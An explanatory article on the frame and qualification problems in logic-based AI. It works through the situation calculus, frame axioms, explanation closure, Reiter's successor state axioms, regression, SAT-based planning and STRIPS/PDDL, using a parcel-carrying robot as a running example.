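# The frame problem and the qualification problem: how agents reason about what actions leave unchanged and when actions fail

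## What the frame problem and the qualification problem are

The frame problem and the qualification problem arise in describing actions precisely enough for a machine to reason about them. The frame problem is how to represent what actions leave unchanged without stating each non-change separately. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to succeed. Both come from logic-based artificial intelligence, in which a program stores knowledge as sentences of formal logic and chooses actions by proving from those sentences that the actions will reach its goal. Such a program cannot draw a conclusion that does not follow from its sentences, even if the conclusion would be obvious to a person.

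### A telephone call

Both problems appear in one early example. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted to prove that a caller who looks up someone's number in the phone book and dials it will get into conversation with that person. They wrote down the premises that seemed necessary. The caller has a phone book and a telephone, and the other person is listed in the book and is at home. Anyone who has the book and looks up a listed name then knows the number. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home gets into conversation with that person.

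The conclusion does not follow, because the premises establish only that the caller has the telephone and the other person is at home at the start. The caller dials later, after looking up the number in the phone book, and the premises don't rule out that looking it up causes the caller to lose the telephone or the other person to leave home. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by extending the premise that whoever looks up a number learns it. They added that the person looking it up still has everything they had before, and that the other person stays where they were. They called these additions "quite ad hoc".

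One such addition is harmless, but a longer plan needs many. McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. A fluent is a fact or quantity that can change over time, such as a parcel's location. They sketched a solution that treats an action like an assignment in a programming language, which changes one variable and leaves the rest alone. The problem gets its name from that sketch. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), a draft for a workshop, McCarthy traced the word "frame" to the co-ordinate frames of geometry and added that "persistence problem" might have been a better name.

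Even the repaired proof leaves out ways the call could fail. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that the caller may not learn the number by looking it up, because the page may be missing from the book, the caller may be blind, someone may have deliberately inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, or the other person may have got a telephone only recently. Dialling may not lead to a conversation, because the phone system may be out of order or the other person may suddenly fall ill. An author could add a clause to the premises for each of these mishaps, but anyone can go on inventing more, so the premises would never be complete. McCarthy and Hayes described the difficulty as "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong". They did not yet have a name for it, but McCarthy later called it the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980)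 and proposed a treatment.

The frame problem and the qualification problem are easy to confuse because in both, missing information keeps an obvious conclusion from following. The frame problem is that somebody has to write down the countless things an action does not change, such as the fact that looking up a number doesn't make a telephone disappear. The qualification problem is that somebody has to allow for the countless things that occasionally make an action fail, such as a dead phone line.

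### Situations, fluents and actions

McCarthy and Hayes worked in a notation called the situation calculus. Most later work on formalizing action grew out of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In 1969 they defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe that in full, so the calculus contains only some facts about it. Later work, including Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999), identifies a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it, and the word has that meaning from here on. Under this definition, painting a door once and painting it twice in the same colour lead to different situations, even though exactly the same facts may be true afterwards.

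A fluent has a value in each situation. For example, the fluent "It is raining in Leeds" is true in some situations and false in others. The expression result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when an agent performs action a in situation s.

A small example will serve throughout. A robot can do four things: carry a parcel into a store, return it to where it came from, paint it red, and switch on a lamp. Four fluents describe its world: inStore (the parcel is in the store), red (the parcel is red), lampOn and doorOpen. Carrying and returning both need the door open. For every situation s, these formulas hold, where the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

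```
doorOpen(s) → inStore(result(carry, s))
doorOpen(s) → ¬inStore(result(return, s))
red(result(paint, s))
lampOn(result(switchOn, s))
```

Each is an effect axiom, a formula that describes what an action changes. The open door is a precondition, a condition that must hold for an action to be possible or to have its stated effect. Here it is required only for the effect. The robot may try to carry the parcel with the door shut, but the axiom then doesn't determine where the parcel ends up.

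Four actions and four fluents make sixteen pairs:

| Action | inStore | red | lampOn | doorOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | becomes true | no change | no change | no change |
| return | becomes false | no change | no change | no change |
| paint | no change | becomes true | no change | no change |
| switchOn | no change | no change | becomes true | no change |

Four of the pairs are effects and twelve are non-changes. The effect axioms cover only the four effects, so the program cannot prove that even a very simple plan will work. Suppose that at the start, in situation S0, the door is open and the parcel is outside, unpainted. The robot is to paint the parcel and then carry it in, so that a red parcel ends up in the store. The program can prove that the parcel is red after the painting. To apply the axiom for carrying, it must also prove that the door is still open then. It cannot,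 because it has only the fact that the door was open in S0, and a world in which painting a parcel slams the door satisfies all four axioms. Even if we add the fact that the door is still open, the program can prove only that the parcel reaches the store. It cannot prove that the parcel arrives red, because a world in which carrying the parcel strips off the paint also satisfies the axioms.

Two more formulas rescue the plan:

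```
doorOpen(s) → doorOpen(result(paint, s))
red(s) → red(result(carry, s))
```

These are frame axioms, each stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The formula about the door serves the same purpose as the extra hypothesis that the caller still has the telephone.

An agent must be able to infer that what was false before an action is still false afterward, just as it must for what was true. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), imagined a room with Alice in it and Bob and Carol outside. Bob enters. An axiom about entering implies that Bob is now in the room, but not that Alice is still there or that Carol is still outside. Similarly, in the robot's world, a program with only the effect axioms cannot rule out that painting the parcel switches on the lamp.

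Twelve non-changes are easy to write down, but larger domains can have far more. With a hundred actions and a thousand fluents, where each action changes five fluents, there are 500 effects to describe and 99,500 non-changes. McCarthy, in *The Frame Problem Today*, thought it infeasible to write so many axioms for a general database of common sense. He also thought it must be unnecessary, because people are not conscious of large numbers of such facts and leave them out when they describe an action to others. The first reason is weak, since people may well store many facts they are not aware of. The second is stronger. A listener who is told only that the robot painted the parcel infers that the door stayed open, and a good formalism should allow the same inference from an equally short description.

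The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing them all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person walks into a room. The direct effect is that the person is in the room, and one of the many indirect effects is that the person's shirt is in the room too.

Researchers still use these terms. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) name the frame, ramification and qualification problems as the three hard problems in reasoning about action. They found that the errors large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text) make on such tasks are closely related to these three problems. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) uses fluents to describe software agents that load new tools while they work. In its running example, an agent loads a calculator, and the fluent taskDone stays false because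 loading a tool does not affect it.

### Rules with open-ended exceptions

The twelve non-changes in the robot's world all follow the law of inertia: a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Similarly, an action has its usual effect unless something prevents it. These two rules cannot simply be written down in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, because the exceptions covered by each "unless" form an open-ended set.

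The obstacle is a property called monotonicity. If a sentence q follows from a set of premises A, then q also follows from any larger set that contains A. McCarthy explained that this is because each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom, or a consequence of earlier lines, so a proof from A is also a proof from the larger set. Monotonicity is desirable in mathematics, where a theorem should remain proved when new theorems are added.

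Consider the frame axiom that a red parcel stays red when the robot carries it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* describes an exception to an axiom of this kind, in which the object lands in a pot of paint. Suppose the robot drops the parcel into a tub of white paint just inside the store, and the designer adds a formula implying that the parcel is no longer red. The old axiom still implies that the parcel is red, so both conclusions can be proved, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

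The designer could write the exception into the axiom instead, so that a red parcel stays red if there is no tub of paint behind the door. The program must then prove that there is no tub before it can conclude anything about the colour, and it can't prove this just from having no information about tubs. It would also have to rule out rain, spilled solvent and a colleague with a brush if the designer added those exceptions. The unqualified axiom leads to contradictions, but the qualified one hardly ever applies and is still incomplete, because people can always think of more exceptions.

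Classical logic still works when the designer can list every fluent and action in the domain. If there are only the four fluents and four actions, twelve frame axioms are enough to state what each action leaves unchanged, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have handled quite complex domains by writing out the non-changes in this way. In a closed domain, then, the frame problem is how to state the non-changes concisely. The qualification problem is harder because the designer can't list every condition that could make an action fail. The robot's axiom for carrying mentions only the door, but the battery may be flat or the parcel may be frozen to the ground, and adding conditions for both would still leave others out.

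An open-ended rule needs nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a reasoner can withdraw an earlier conclusion after learning something new. McCarthy illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Anyone who tries the puzzle assumes that there is no bridge, without being told so. If someone adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream, the solver gives up the conclusion that everybody has to cross by boat, even though the new fact contradicts nothing in the original puzzle.

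McCarthy and Hayes had already tried something similar for the telephone call. Their rule starts from the sentence that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation. If a conversation is also consistent with everything else the program has on record, the program may conclude that there will *probably* be one. It can no longer conclude this if it is also told that the phone system is broken and that no call goes through on a broken system. No general procedure can check consistency for first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), so McCarthy and Hayes suggested a weaker version that relies on whatever consistency a particular proof procedure can establish. They warned that the ideas were very tentative and might prove useless. They also remarked that the same treatment might resolve many of the difficulties about unchanged facts, so they saw inertia and normal success as the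 same kind of rule.

Probabilities are an obvious alternative to "normally". McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a formalism would eventually need them, but objected to attaching a number to every sentence because people ordinarily lack the information to supply the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the 1980s fully quantitative methods were clearly preferable to nonmonotonic logic in many applications involving uncertainty. However, someone still has to decide which possibilities receive a probability, and a person solving the river puzzle does not start by estimating the chance that there is a bridge.

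### Three questions about what stays the same

Writers often use the term "frame problem" for different questions, and an answer to one may not help with another.

One question is how to write down what actions leave unchanged. Thielscher calls this the representational frame problem, and it is measured by the length of the description. The robot example needs twelve extra axioms and the general case needs nearly mn, while the ideal is none.

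Computing with the non-changes is a separate problem, which Thielscher calls the inferential frame problem. Suppose the robot switches on the lamp, paints the parcel and then carries it in. Before the program can apply the axiom for carrying, it must infer that the door is still open after the first action, and again after the second. To know the whole state at every step of a fifty-action plan, with the door open throughout, the program needs 200 fluent values. Fifty come from effect axioms, and the program has to carry the other 150 forward, one at a time, from each situation to the next. A shorter description need not reduce this work. Thielscher discusses a compact style of axiom that needs no frame axioms, but observes that a proof may still have to carry each unchanged fact separately through every intermediate situation.

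Another problem is working out which facts an action affects. It does not arise in the robot's world because the designer chose four fluents and filled in the table by hand. In an actual shop, carrying a parcel through the door may also trip a sensor, block an aisle, put the stock records out of date and let the heat out. Neither a concise notation nor a fast algorithm can determine which of these effects belong in the table. Philosophers took this up as a question of relevance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the epistemological frame problem. A robot that works among people will face it too, because it will eventually have to judge the consequences of an action that has no row in the table.

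## Writing non-changes as axioms

When the designer can list every action and fluent, the most direct way to state non-changes in classical logic is to write out all the frame axioms. Researchers later found much shorter descriptions, which start from the possible causes of each change.

### Frame axioms in full

Carrying the parcel leaves three fluents alone, and so does switching on the lamp. Six frame axioms state this for every situation s, where ↔ means "if and only if":

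```
red(result(carry, s)) ↔ red(s)
lampOn(result(carry, s)) ↔ lampOn(s)
doorOpen(result(carry, s)) ↔ doorOpen(s)
inStore(result(switchOn, s)) ↔ inStore(s)
red(result(switchOn, s)) ↔ red(s)
doorOpen(result(switchOn, s)) ↔ doorOpen(s)
```

Returning the parcel needs the same three axioms as carrying it. Painting needs three more, for inStore, lampOn and doorOpen, which makes twelve. Each axiom combines two claims. For example, the one about colour and carrying implies both that a red parcel stays red and that an unpainted parcel stays unpainted. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, count such claims separately, so they put the number of frame axioms at about twice the number of actions times the number of fluents.

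Suppose a clerk wants to inspect the parcel in the store with the lamp on. The robot's plan is to carry the parcel in and then switch on the lamp. Let S1 be the situation after the carrying and S2 the situation after both actions. With only the effect axioms, an attempted proof gets this far:

```
1. doorOpen(S0)     given
2. inStore(S1)      from line 1 and the effect axiom for carry
3. lampOn(S2)       from the effect axiom for switchOn
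4. inStore(S2)      does not follow
```

As with the plan to paint the parcel, the effect axioms allow a world in which the plan fails, such as a store where the lamp switch also starts a conveyor belt that takes the parcel back outside. The frame axiom for inStore and switchOn rules out such a world. Applying it to S1 lets us derive line 4 from line 2.

An effect that depends on circumstances also needs frame axioms for the circumstances in which it does not occur. The robot's effect axiom for carrying applies only when the door is open. A designer who wants the parcel to stay put when the robot tries to carry it through a shut door has to add another formula:

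```
¬doorOpen(s) → (inStore(result(carry, s)) ↔ inStore(s))
```

Brachman and Levesque give a more complex example, in which fragile objects break when a robot drops them. If the robot drops y, an unbroken object x stays unbroken as long as x and y are different objects or x is not fragile.

Each new action or fluent requires more frame axioms as the domain grows. Suppose the designer adds a fifth action, label, and a fifth fluent, labelled. One effect axiom covers the new effect, but the designer must also write eight frame axioms, because labelling doesn't change the four old fluents and the four old actions don't change labelled. In a domain with 50 actions and 200 fluents, a new action that changes three fluents needs 197 frame axioms, and a new fluent that only one of the 50 actions changes needs 49. If the designer forgets one, the program gives no error message but may be unable to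 prove that a good plan works. Old axioms can also become false. If somebody fits the door with a spring that shuts it behind the robot, the designer has to find and remove the axiom that carrying leaves the door as it was.

### Listing the causes of each change

In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed reversing the description, so that the designer states which actions could have produced each kind of change. Schubert developed the proposal in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990). He called the formulas explanation closure axioms because each one lists all the possible explanations for a change.

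Schubert's main example is a robot R that can walk about, paint or dye objects, pick them up, put them down and drop them. If R is holding an object x and is no longer holding it after some action a, then a was either putting x down or dropping it. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the axiom is:

```
holding(R, x, s) ∧ ¬holding(R, x, result(a, s))
    → a = putDown(R, x) ∨ a = drop(R, x)
```

Suppose the robot walks across the room with a box. If it were no longer holding the box at the end, the closure axiom would imply that the walk was an act of putting down or dropping the box. But by another group of axioms, the unique names axioms, actions with different names are different actions, so the walk was neither. The robot must therefore still be holding the box.

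This proof uses only one fact about walking, that it is neither putting down nor dropping. The same closure axiom therefore works for painting, dyeing and any action the designer adds later, as long as that action does not make the robot let go. With frame axioms, each of those actions would need its own formula about holding.

For the parcel robot, the closure axioms for inStore are:

```
¬inStore(s) ∧ inStore(result(a, s)) → a = carry
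inStore(s) ∧ ¬inStore(result(a, s)) → a = return
```

The robot's world needs eight such axioms, two per fluent, which is only a little better than twelve. A world with 200 fluents needs 400, however many actions it has. Schubert argued that closure axioms need not be much longer in total than the effect axioms. An effect axiom might state that an object changes colour if someone paints or dyes it, and the closure axiom adds that it changes colour only if someone does so. He admitted that his argument was about how people naturally describe familiar domains and could probably never become a precise theorem.

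Closure axioms have another advantage when there is more than one agent. McCarthy and Hayes added a premise that looking up a phone number leaves the other person where they were, but that person may go out in the meantime. Schubert imagined a room with a man, a robot and a cat in a box. The man only walks, and the robot only picks up the box and carries it. Nobody has painted or dyed anything, so the doormat is still the same colour. The argument does not need the premise that colours never change while someone is walking, which would be false if someone else were painting.

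Closure axioms also allow for ignorance. Suppose that a fragile object breaks when the robot drops it, and that nobody knows whether a particular cup is fragile. Schubert's closure axiom for breaking is that if an object breaks, the robot dropped it. After the robot drops the cup, the axioms leave open whether it is broken or intact, which is correct given what is known. Schubert objected that methods which assume as little change as possible would imply that the cup survived, and hence that it was not fragile. The closure axiom also supports reasoning backwards, so if the cup broke during some unidentified action, it follows that the action was a drop.

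He made the same point about a robot that goes to one of two adjacent windows. It may or may not end up next to the other window, depending on where it stops. To show the risk of assuming that it won't, Schubert suggested imagining that the second window has its blinds open and a sniper is watching from across the street. His closure axiom is that the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to something that is not remote from that object. This implies that painting a box does not bring the robot next to anything new, but it leaves open whether the robot ends up next to the second window.

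This approach requires someone to know all the causes of a change. Schubert conceded that everyday explanations of this kind occasionally fail, and he confined his main claims to predictable worlds "free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes".

### One formula per fluent

In Schubert's approach, the designer writes the closure axioms by hand. Edwin Pednault had shown in 1989 how to generate frame axioms mechanically from effect axioms, but his method gave separate axioms for each pair of an action and a fluent. According to the history in Vo and Foo (2011), *Reasoning about Action*, Reiter combined the two approaches in *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991). His procedure mechanically generates one axiom for each fluent, called a successor state axiom, which gives the fluent's value after any action.

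Reiter's approach puts the conditions for performing an action into separate precondition axioms. For the parcel robot, these are:

```
possible(carry, s) ↔ doorOpen(s)
possible(return, s) ↔ doorOpen(s)
possible(paint, s)
possible(switchOn, s)
```

Carrying the parcel is now possible only if the door is open, whereas before, the door had to be open only for the action to have its effect. The formulas that follow apply only to actions that are possible in s.

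The derivation begins by collecting all the actions that make a fluent true and all those that make it false. For inStore there is one of each, and the effect axioms become statements about an arbitrary action a:

```
a = carry → inStore(result(a, s))
a = return → ¬inStore(result(a, s))
```

If several actions could bring the parcel in, they would all go on the left of the same formula, joined by "or". In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object breaks if it is fragile and a robot drops it, or if a bomb explodes next to it.

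The next step is to assume that the collection is complete, so that only carry brings the parcel in and only return takes it out. The two closure axioms for inStore express this assumption.

The effect axioms and closure axioms together settle where the parcel is after any possible action. Suppose it is in the store after a. If it was outside before, a must have been carry. If it was already inside, a cannot have been return, because returning it would have taken it out. Conversely, carrying it puts it in the store, and a parcel that is already there stays there unless a is return. So the four formulas reduce to one equivalence:

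```
inStore(result(a, s)) ↔ a = carry ∨ (inStore(s) ∧ a ≠ return)
```

For carry, the right-hand side is true. For return, both alternatives are false, so the parcel is outside. For paint and switchOn, the right-hand side reduces to inStore(s), so the parcel stays where it was.

The same steps work for any fluent F. Let P(a, s) stand for all the conditions under which action a makes F true in situation s, and N(a, s) for all those under which it makes F false. If P and N never hold together, the result is:

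```
F(result(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))
```

In other words, F is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action did not make it false. The robot's other three fluents have simpler axioms, because no action removes paint, turns off the lamp or moves the door:

```
red(result(a, s)) ↔ a = paint ∨ red(s)
lampOn(result(a, s)) ↔ a = switchOn ∨ lampOn(s)
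doorOpen(result(a, s)) ↔ doorOpen(s)
```

With the unique names axioms, these four formulas imply all twelve frame axioms for possible actions.

The completeness assumption adds information that the effect axioms do not contain. In Schubert's cup example, Reiter's procedure starts from the effect axiom that fragile objects break when the robot drops them, and generates an axiom that anything that breaks was both dropped and fragile. Schubert's closure axiom implies only that it was dropped. If sturdy cups also sometimes break when dropped, the generated axiom is false but Schubert's is still true.

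Suppose the designer now adds an action washOff, which removes the paint. The existing axiom for red implies that a red parcel stays red whatever the robot does, so adding the new effect axiom to it would produce a contradiction. The designer has to run the procedure again and replace the old axiom:

```
red(result(a, s)) ↔ a = paint ∨ (red(s) ∧ a ≠ washOff)
```

This lets the approach use classical logic. Reasoning from a fixed set of axioms is monotonic, and old conclusions disappear only when the designer replaces an axiom. Brachman and Levesque see a practical advantage in this, because the designer adds only effect axioms and cannot leave out a non-change by accident.

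The saving is large in big domains. A domain with 50 actions and 200 fluents has 10,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes three fluents, 150 of those pairs are effects and 9,850 are non-changes.

| Actions | Fluents | Changes per action | Frame axioms | Successor state axioms | Precondition axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 200 | 3 | 9,850 | 200 | 50 |
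| 100 | 200 | 3 | 19,700 | 200 | 100 |

A description needs precondition axioms whether it uses frame axioms or successor state axioms, so they don't affect the comparison. In the 50-action domain, 200 successor state axioms replace 9,850 frame axioms and 150 effect axioms. The successor state axioms are also short on average. Brachman and Levesque point out that the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, and this domain has only 150 effects across the 200 axioms. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) notes that an axiom can become very long if thousands or millions of actions affect its fluent.

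The table also leaves out the unique names axioms. With one axiom for each pair of actions, 50 actions need 1,225. This matters little in practice, because a program can compare two names and treat different ones as different actions.

### Reducing a question about the future to one about the start

Successor state axioms let a program answer questions about a plan by working backwards, a method called regression. The program uses the axioms to replace a question about the situation after the last action with an equivalent question about the situation before that action. It repeats this until the question is only about the initial situation.

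The door is open at the start, and the plan is to paint the parcel and then carry it into the store. Is the parcel red at the end?

```
red(result(carry, result(paint, S0)))
carry = paint ∨ red(result(paint, S0))     axiom for red, with a = carry
red(result(paint, S0))                     carry is not paint
paint = paint ∨ red(S0)                    axiom for red, with a = paint
true
```

Checking whether the parcel is in the store takes one step, because one of the alternatives in the axiom for inStore becomes "carry = carry". The program must also check that the robot can carry the parcel after painting. The precondition axiom requires doorOpen(result(paint, S0)), which regresses to doorOpen(S0), and this holds because the door was open at the start.

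Often the answer depends on the starting point. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of a switch that an agent toggles twice. The switch is up after an action if it was down and the action was toggle, or if it was up and the action was something else:

```
up(result(a, s)) ↔ (¬up(s) ∧ a = toggle) ∨ (up(s) ∧ a ≠ toggle)
```

Regression reduces the question of whether the switch is up after two toggles to whether it is down after one, and then to whether it was up at the start. This proves that two toggles return the switch to its starting position, even if that position is unknown.

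Reiter proved that regression is sound and complete, meaning that it gives only correct answers and never misses one that follows from the axioms. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes two drawbacks. The first is that the formula can grow exponentially. If every step replaces each fluent with a formula containing two fluents, and nothing simplifies, a question about one fluent after ten actions becomes a formula with 1,024 fluents. The second is that the program has to regress each question separately, which is impractical when there are many questions. This is one reason to store the current state instead.

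### What "sometimes" concedes

The subtitle of Reiter's paper includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". The solution depends on the completeness assumption, which fails if a fluent can change for a reason the designer has not listed.

Suppose a colleague takes the parcel out of the store while the robot is switching on the lamp. The axiom for inStore implies that the parcel is still there. If a camera shows that it is gone, the observation contradicts the axioms, and classical logic has no way to withdraw only the conclusion that the parcel stayed put. Vo and Foo call the assumption behind this domain omniscience, because the reasoner must know about every action that could change a fluent. They add that monotonic solutions like Reiter's also assume that actions always succeed, so they do not handle incomplete preconditions.

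Constraints between fluents cause a different failure. Suppose the designer adds a fluent lit, for the store being lit, together with the constraint that the store is lit whenever the lamp is on. No effect axiom mentions lit, so the procedure generates an axiom by which no action ever changes it:

```
lampOn(s) → lit(s)
lit(result(a, s)) ↔ lit(s)
```

If the store is dark and the robot switches on the lamp, the constraint implies that the store is now lit, but the generated axiom implies that it is still dark. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018) explain that constraints can contain effect axioms implicitly. The designer's list of effects is then incomplete, even though it includes every direct effect. Adding switchOn to the causes of lit fixes the problem here. In *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem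 (Sometimes)*, McIlraith (1997) showed how to automate such additions for a restricted class of constraints, but indirect effects in general need other methods.

Reiter's solution also requires each action to have a definite result, but this restriction is easier to work around. Bacchus and colleagues consider a robot that tries to advance by a distance x but moves a slightly different distance y. They represent the attempt as a large family of actions, advance(x, y), each with a definite result, where the robot controls x but not y. The successor state axiom for the robot's position adds y if the action was advance(x, y) and leaves the position unchanged otherwise. The uncertainty is then about which action took place, and the axiom stays as simple as before.

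### Explanatory frame axioms in planning

Explanation closure also proved useful in planners that search for a plan without doing proofs in the situation calculus. A satisfiability solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. A planner that uses one fixes a number of time steps and creates a variable for each fluent and each action at each step. It then writes a formula describing the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the actions. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the actions whose variables are true form the plan.

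Missing frame axioms prevent a theorem prover from proving that good plans work, but they allow a solver to produce plans that do not work. With only the robot's effect axioms, the solver could get a red parcel into the store by carrying it in and setting red to true at the same moment, without any painting. Kautz, McAllester and Selman (1996), in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, point out that such unintended possibilities are harmless when a program is proving theorems but cause trouble when it is searching for values.

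They describe how to prevent this with Haas and Schubert's axioms, which planning researchers call explanatory frame axioms. For example, if the parcel is not red at one time and is red at the next, the robot painted it in between. Ordinary frame axioms would work too, but they only constrain what happens when an action occurs. If a step contains no action, every fluent can change freely, so the planner must require an action at every step and supply a dummy action for plans that finish early. Explanatory axioms rule out changes in an empty step because they require an action to explain every change.

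They also allow several actions in the same step, so the robot can paint the parcel while it switches on the lamp. Ordinary frame axioms would forbid this, because the axiom that painting leaves the lamp unchanged contradicts the lamp coming on. The planner still needs clauses to prevent conflicting actions from occurring in the same step, such as when one action destroys a precondition of the other.

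For a ten-step plan in the domain with 50 actions and 200 fluents, ordinary frame axioms require 197,000 clauses, counting "stays true" and "stays false" separately, while explanatory axioms require 4,000. An explanatory clause can be longer because it lists every action that could explain the change, and Kautz and colleagues note that in the worst case both sets of axioms have the same total size. They expected the explanatory set to be smaller in practice, because usually only a few actions can explain a given change.

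Ernst, Millstein and Weld (1997) compared ordinary frame axioms with explanatory ones in *Automatic SAT-Compilation of Planning Problems*. Their compiler translated planning problems, such as stacking blocks and the Towers of Hanoi, into formulas in eight ways, combining each kind of axiom with four representations of actions. The two translations that gave the smallest formulas both used explanatory axioms, and the solver was quick on them too, while the two that gave the largest both used ordinary frame axioms. Ernst and colleagues attributed the difference partly to most actions changing few fluents, and partly to the shorter plans that parallel actions make possible.

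## Storing a state and recording only what changes

Most planning programs use neither frame axioms nor successor state axioms. They store a description of the current state. For each action in a plan, they change the entries that the action affects and leave the rest as they were.

### Actions as assignments

McCarthy and Hayes suggested this in 1969 when they compared an action to an assignment in a programming language. They proposed attaching a group of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes, with the understanding that all the others stay the same. If a person p goes from x to y, the whole description is one line in the style of the language ALGOL:

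```
location(p) := tryfor(y, x)
```

The function tryfor allows for failure by returning y if p can get to y, and x if something blocks the way. The line assigns only a location, so if p had a telephone before the walk, p still has it afterwards.

McCarthy and Hayes saw one difficulty with this approach. Parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. For example, a robot and a parcel have separate locations until the robot picks the parcel up. After that, assigning the robot a new location should also change the parcel's. They thought another feature of ALGOL might help but did not pursue the idea.

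### Add lists and delete lists

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Researchers usually cite the conference paper of the same title, Fikes and Nilsson (1971). They wanted to improve on a system by Cordell Green, which turned a planning problem into a single theorem of the situation calculus. Green's theorem prover was very inefficient because it had to search for a good sequence of actions and for proofs about each state at the same time. Nilsson and Fikes considered its need for frame axioms an even more serious problem. One such axiom was that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and the program might have to prove after every move that the same box was still in place.

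STRIPS still uses a theorem prover to answer questions about a single state, such as whether a precondition holds, but a separate procedure computes the next state without proving anything. Each action has a precondition, an add list of facts that become true, and a delete list of facts that may no longer be true. To apply an action, the program checks the precondition, removes the facts on the delete list from its description of the state, and inserts those on the add list. In *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*, McCarthy (1985) remarked that, as far as he knew, the preconditions used in practice were simple enough to check without much theorem proving.

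The parcel robot needs these lists:

| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | doorOpen | inStore | |
| return | doorOpen | | inStore |
| paint | | red | |
| switchOn | | lampOn | |

At the start the door is open, the parcel is outside and unpainted, and the lamp is off. The robot carries the parcel in, paints it and then returns it:

```
start           doorOpen
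after carry     doorOpen, inStore
after paint     doorOpen, inStore, red
after return    doorOpen, red
```

The door is still open before the last action because nothing has removed doorOpen from the list.

The rule for computing the new state is short:

```
new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list
```

A fact is in the new state if it is on the action's add list, or if it was in the old state and is not on the action's delete list. Deletion comes first, so a fact on both lists ends up true. A successor state axiom has the same form, but it is written for one fluent and covers all the actions that affect it, whereas the add and delete lists are written for one action and cover all the fluents it changes.

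In the example, any fact missing from the list is treated as false. This is the usual convention today, and it requires complete knowledge of the initial state. The original STRIPS was more flexible, because its state descriptions could include any formula of first-order logic, and a missing fact was unproved rather than false.

This simplicity limits what STRIPS can express. Brachman and Levesque point out that it represents one state at a time, with no history, and that it cannot reason about actions. The successor state axioms for the parcel robot imply that no sequence of actions closes the door. A STRIPS program cannot express that claim, so it cannot prove it. It can only run particular plans and find the door open at the end of each.

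### PDDL and conditional effects

Many planners now read their problems in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the fluents and the actions, and another gives the objects, the initial state and the goal, so the same actions can serve many problems. Actions have parameters, which lets one description of returning cover every parcel:

```
(:action return
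  :parameters (?p - parcel)
  :precondition (doorOpen)
  :effect (not (inStore ?p)))
```

An effect that begins with "not" works like an entry on the delete list, and any other simple effect works like an entry on the add list.

Plain lists are the same in every state, which makes some actions awkward to describe. For example, toggling a switch needs two actions, one for each starting position. If an action's result depends on k independent yes-or-no conditions, the designer may need 2^k versions of it. Conditional effects, which PDDL took from Pednault's planning language ADL, avoid this:

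```
(:action toggle
  :effect (and (when (up) (not (up)))
               (when (not (up)) (up))))
```

The planner tests both conditions in the state before the action. If it tested the second condition after applying the first effect, a switch that started up would go down and then back up.

A designer can also move a condition from the precondition into the effect. If carrying has no precondition and its effect is "when the door is open, the parcel is in the store", the robot may try to carry the parcel through a shut door, and the parcel stays where it was. The first effect axiom for carrying had the same condition but did not determine where the parcel would be if the door was shut. PDDL treats any effect that the designer leaves out as no change.

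### What makes the lists correct

This convention produces wrong answers if a list is incomplete. Lifschitz worked out what the lists must satisfy in a 1987 analysis of STRIPS. Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, reconstructed his theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The part of their work with the theorem, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, treats an action as a function from states to states. An action's lists are sound if, in every state where its precondition holds:

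- the action can take place;
- every fact on the add list is true afterwards;
- every fact on the delete list is false afterwards, unless it is also on the add list;
- every true fact that is not on the delete list stays true;
- every false fact that is not on the add list stays false.

The theorem is that if the initial description is correct and every action's lists are sound, any plan the program accepts can be carried out, and the program's final description is correct. The proof is by induction on the actions in the plan. If the current description is correct, the next action's precondition really holds, so the action can take place, and the other four conditions make the next description correct too.

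Suppose somebody fits the door with a spring that shuts it behind the robot, but doorOpen is not on the delete list for carrying. The program accepts a plan to carry the parcel in and then return it because its description still contains doorOpen after the first action, but the actual robot is now behind a shut door. Unlike a missing frame axiom, which can only keep the program from finding a good plan, a missing list entry can make it accept a bad one.

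The last two conditions apply to every change, however it comes about. If switching on the lamp lights up a dark store, the add list for switchOn must contain lit as well as lampOn, even though the robot touches only the switch.

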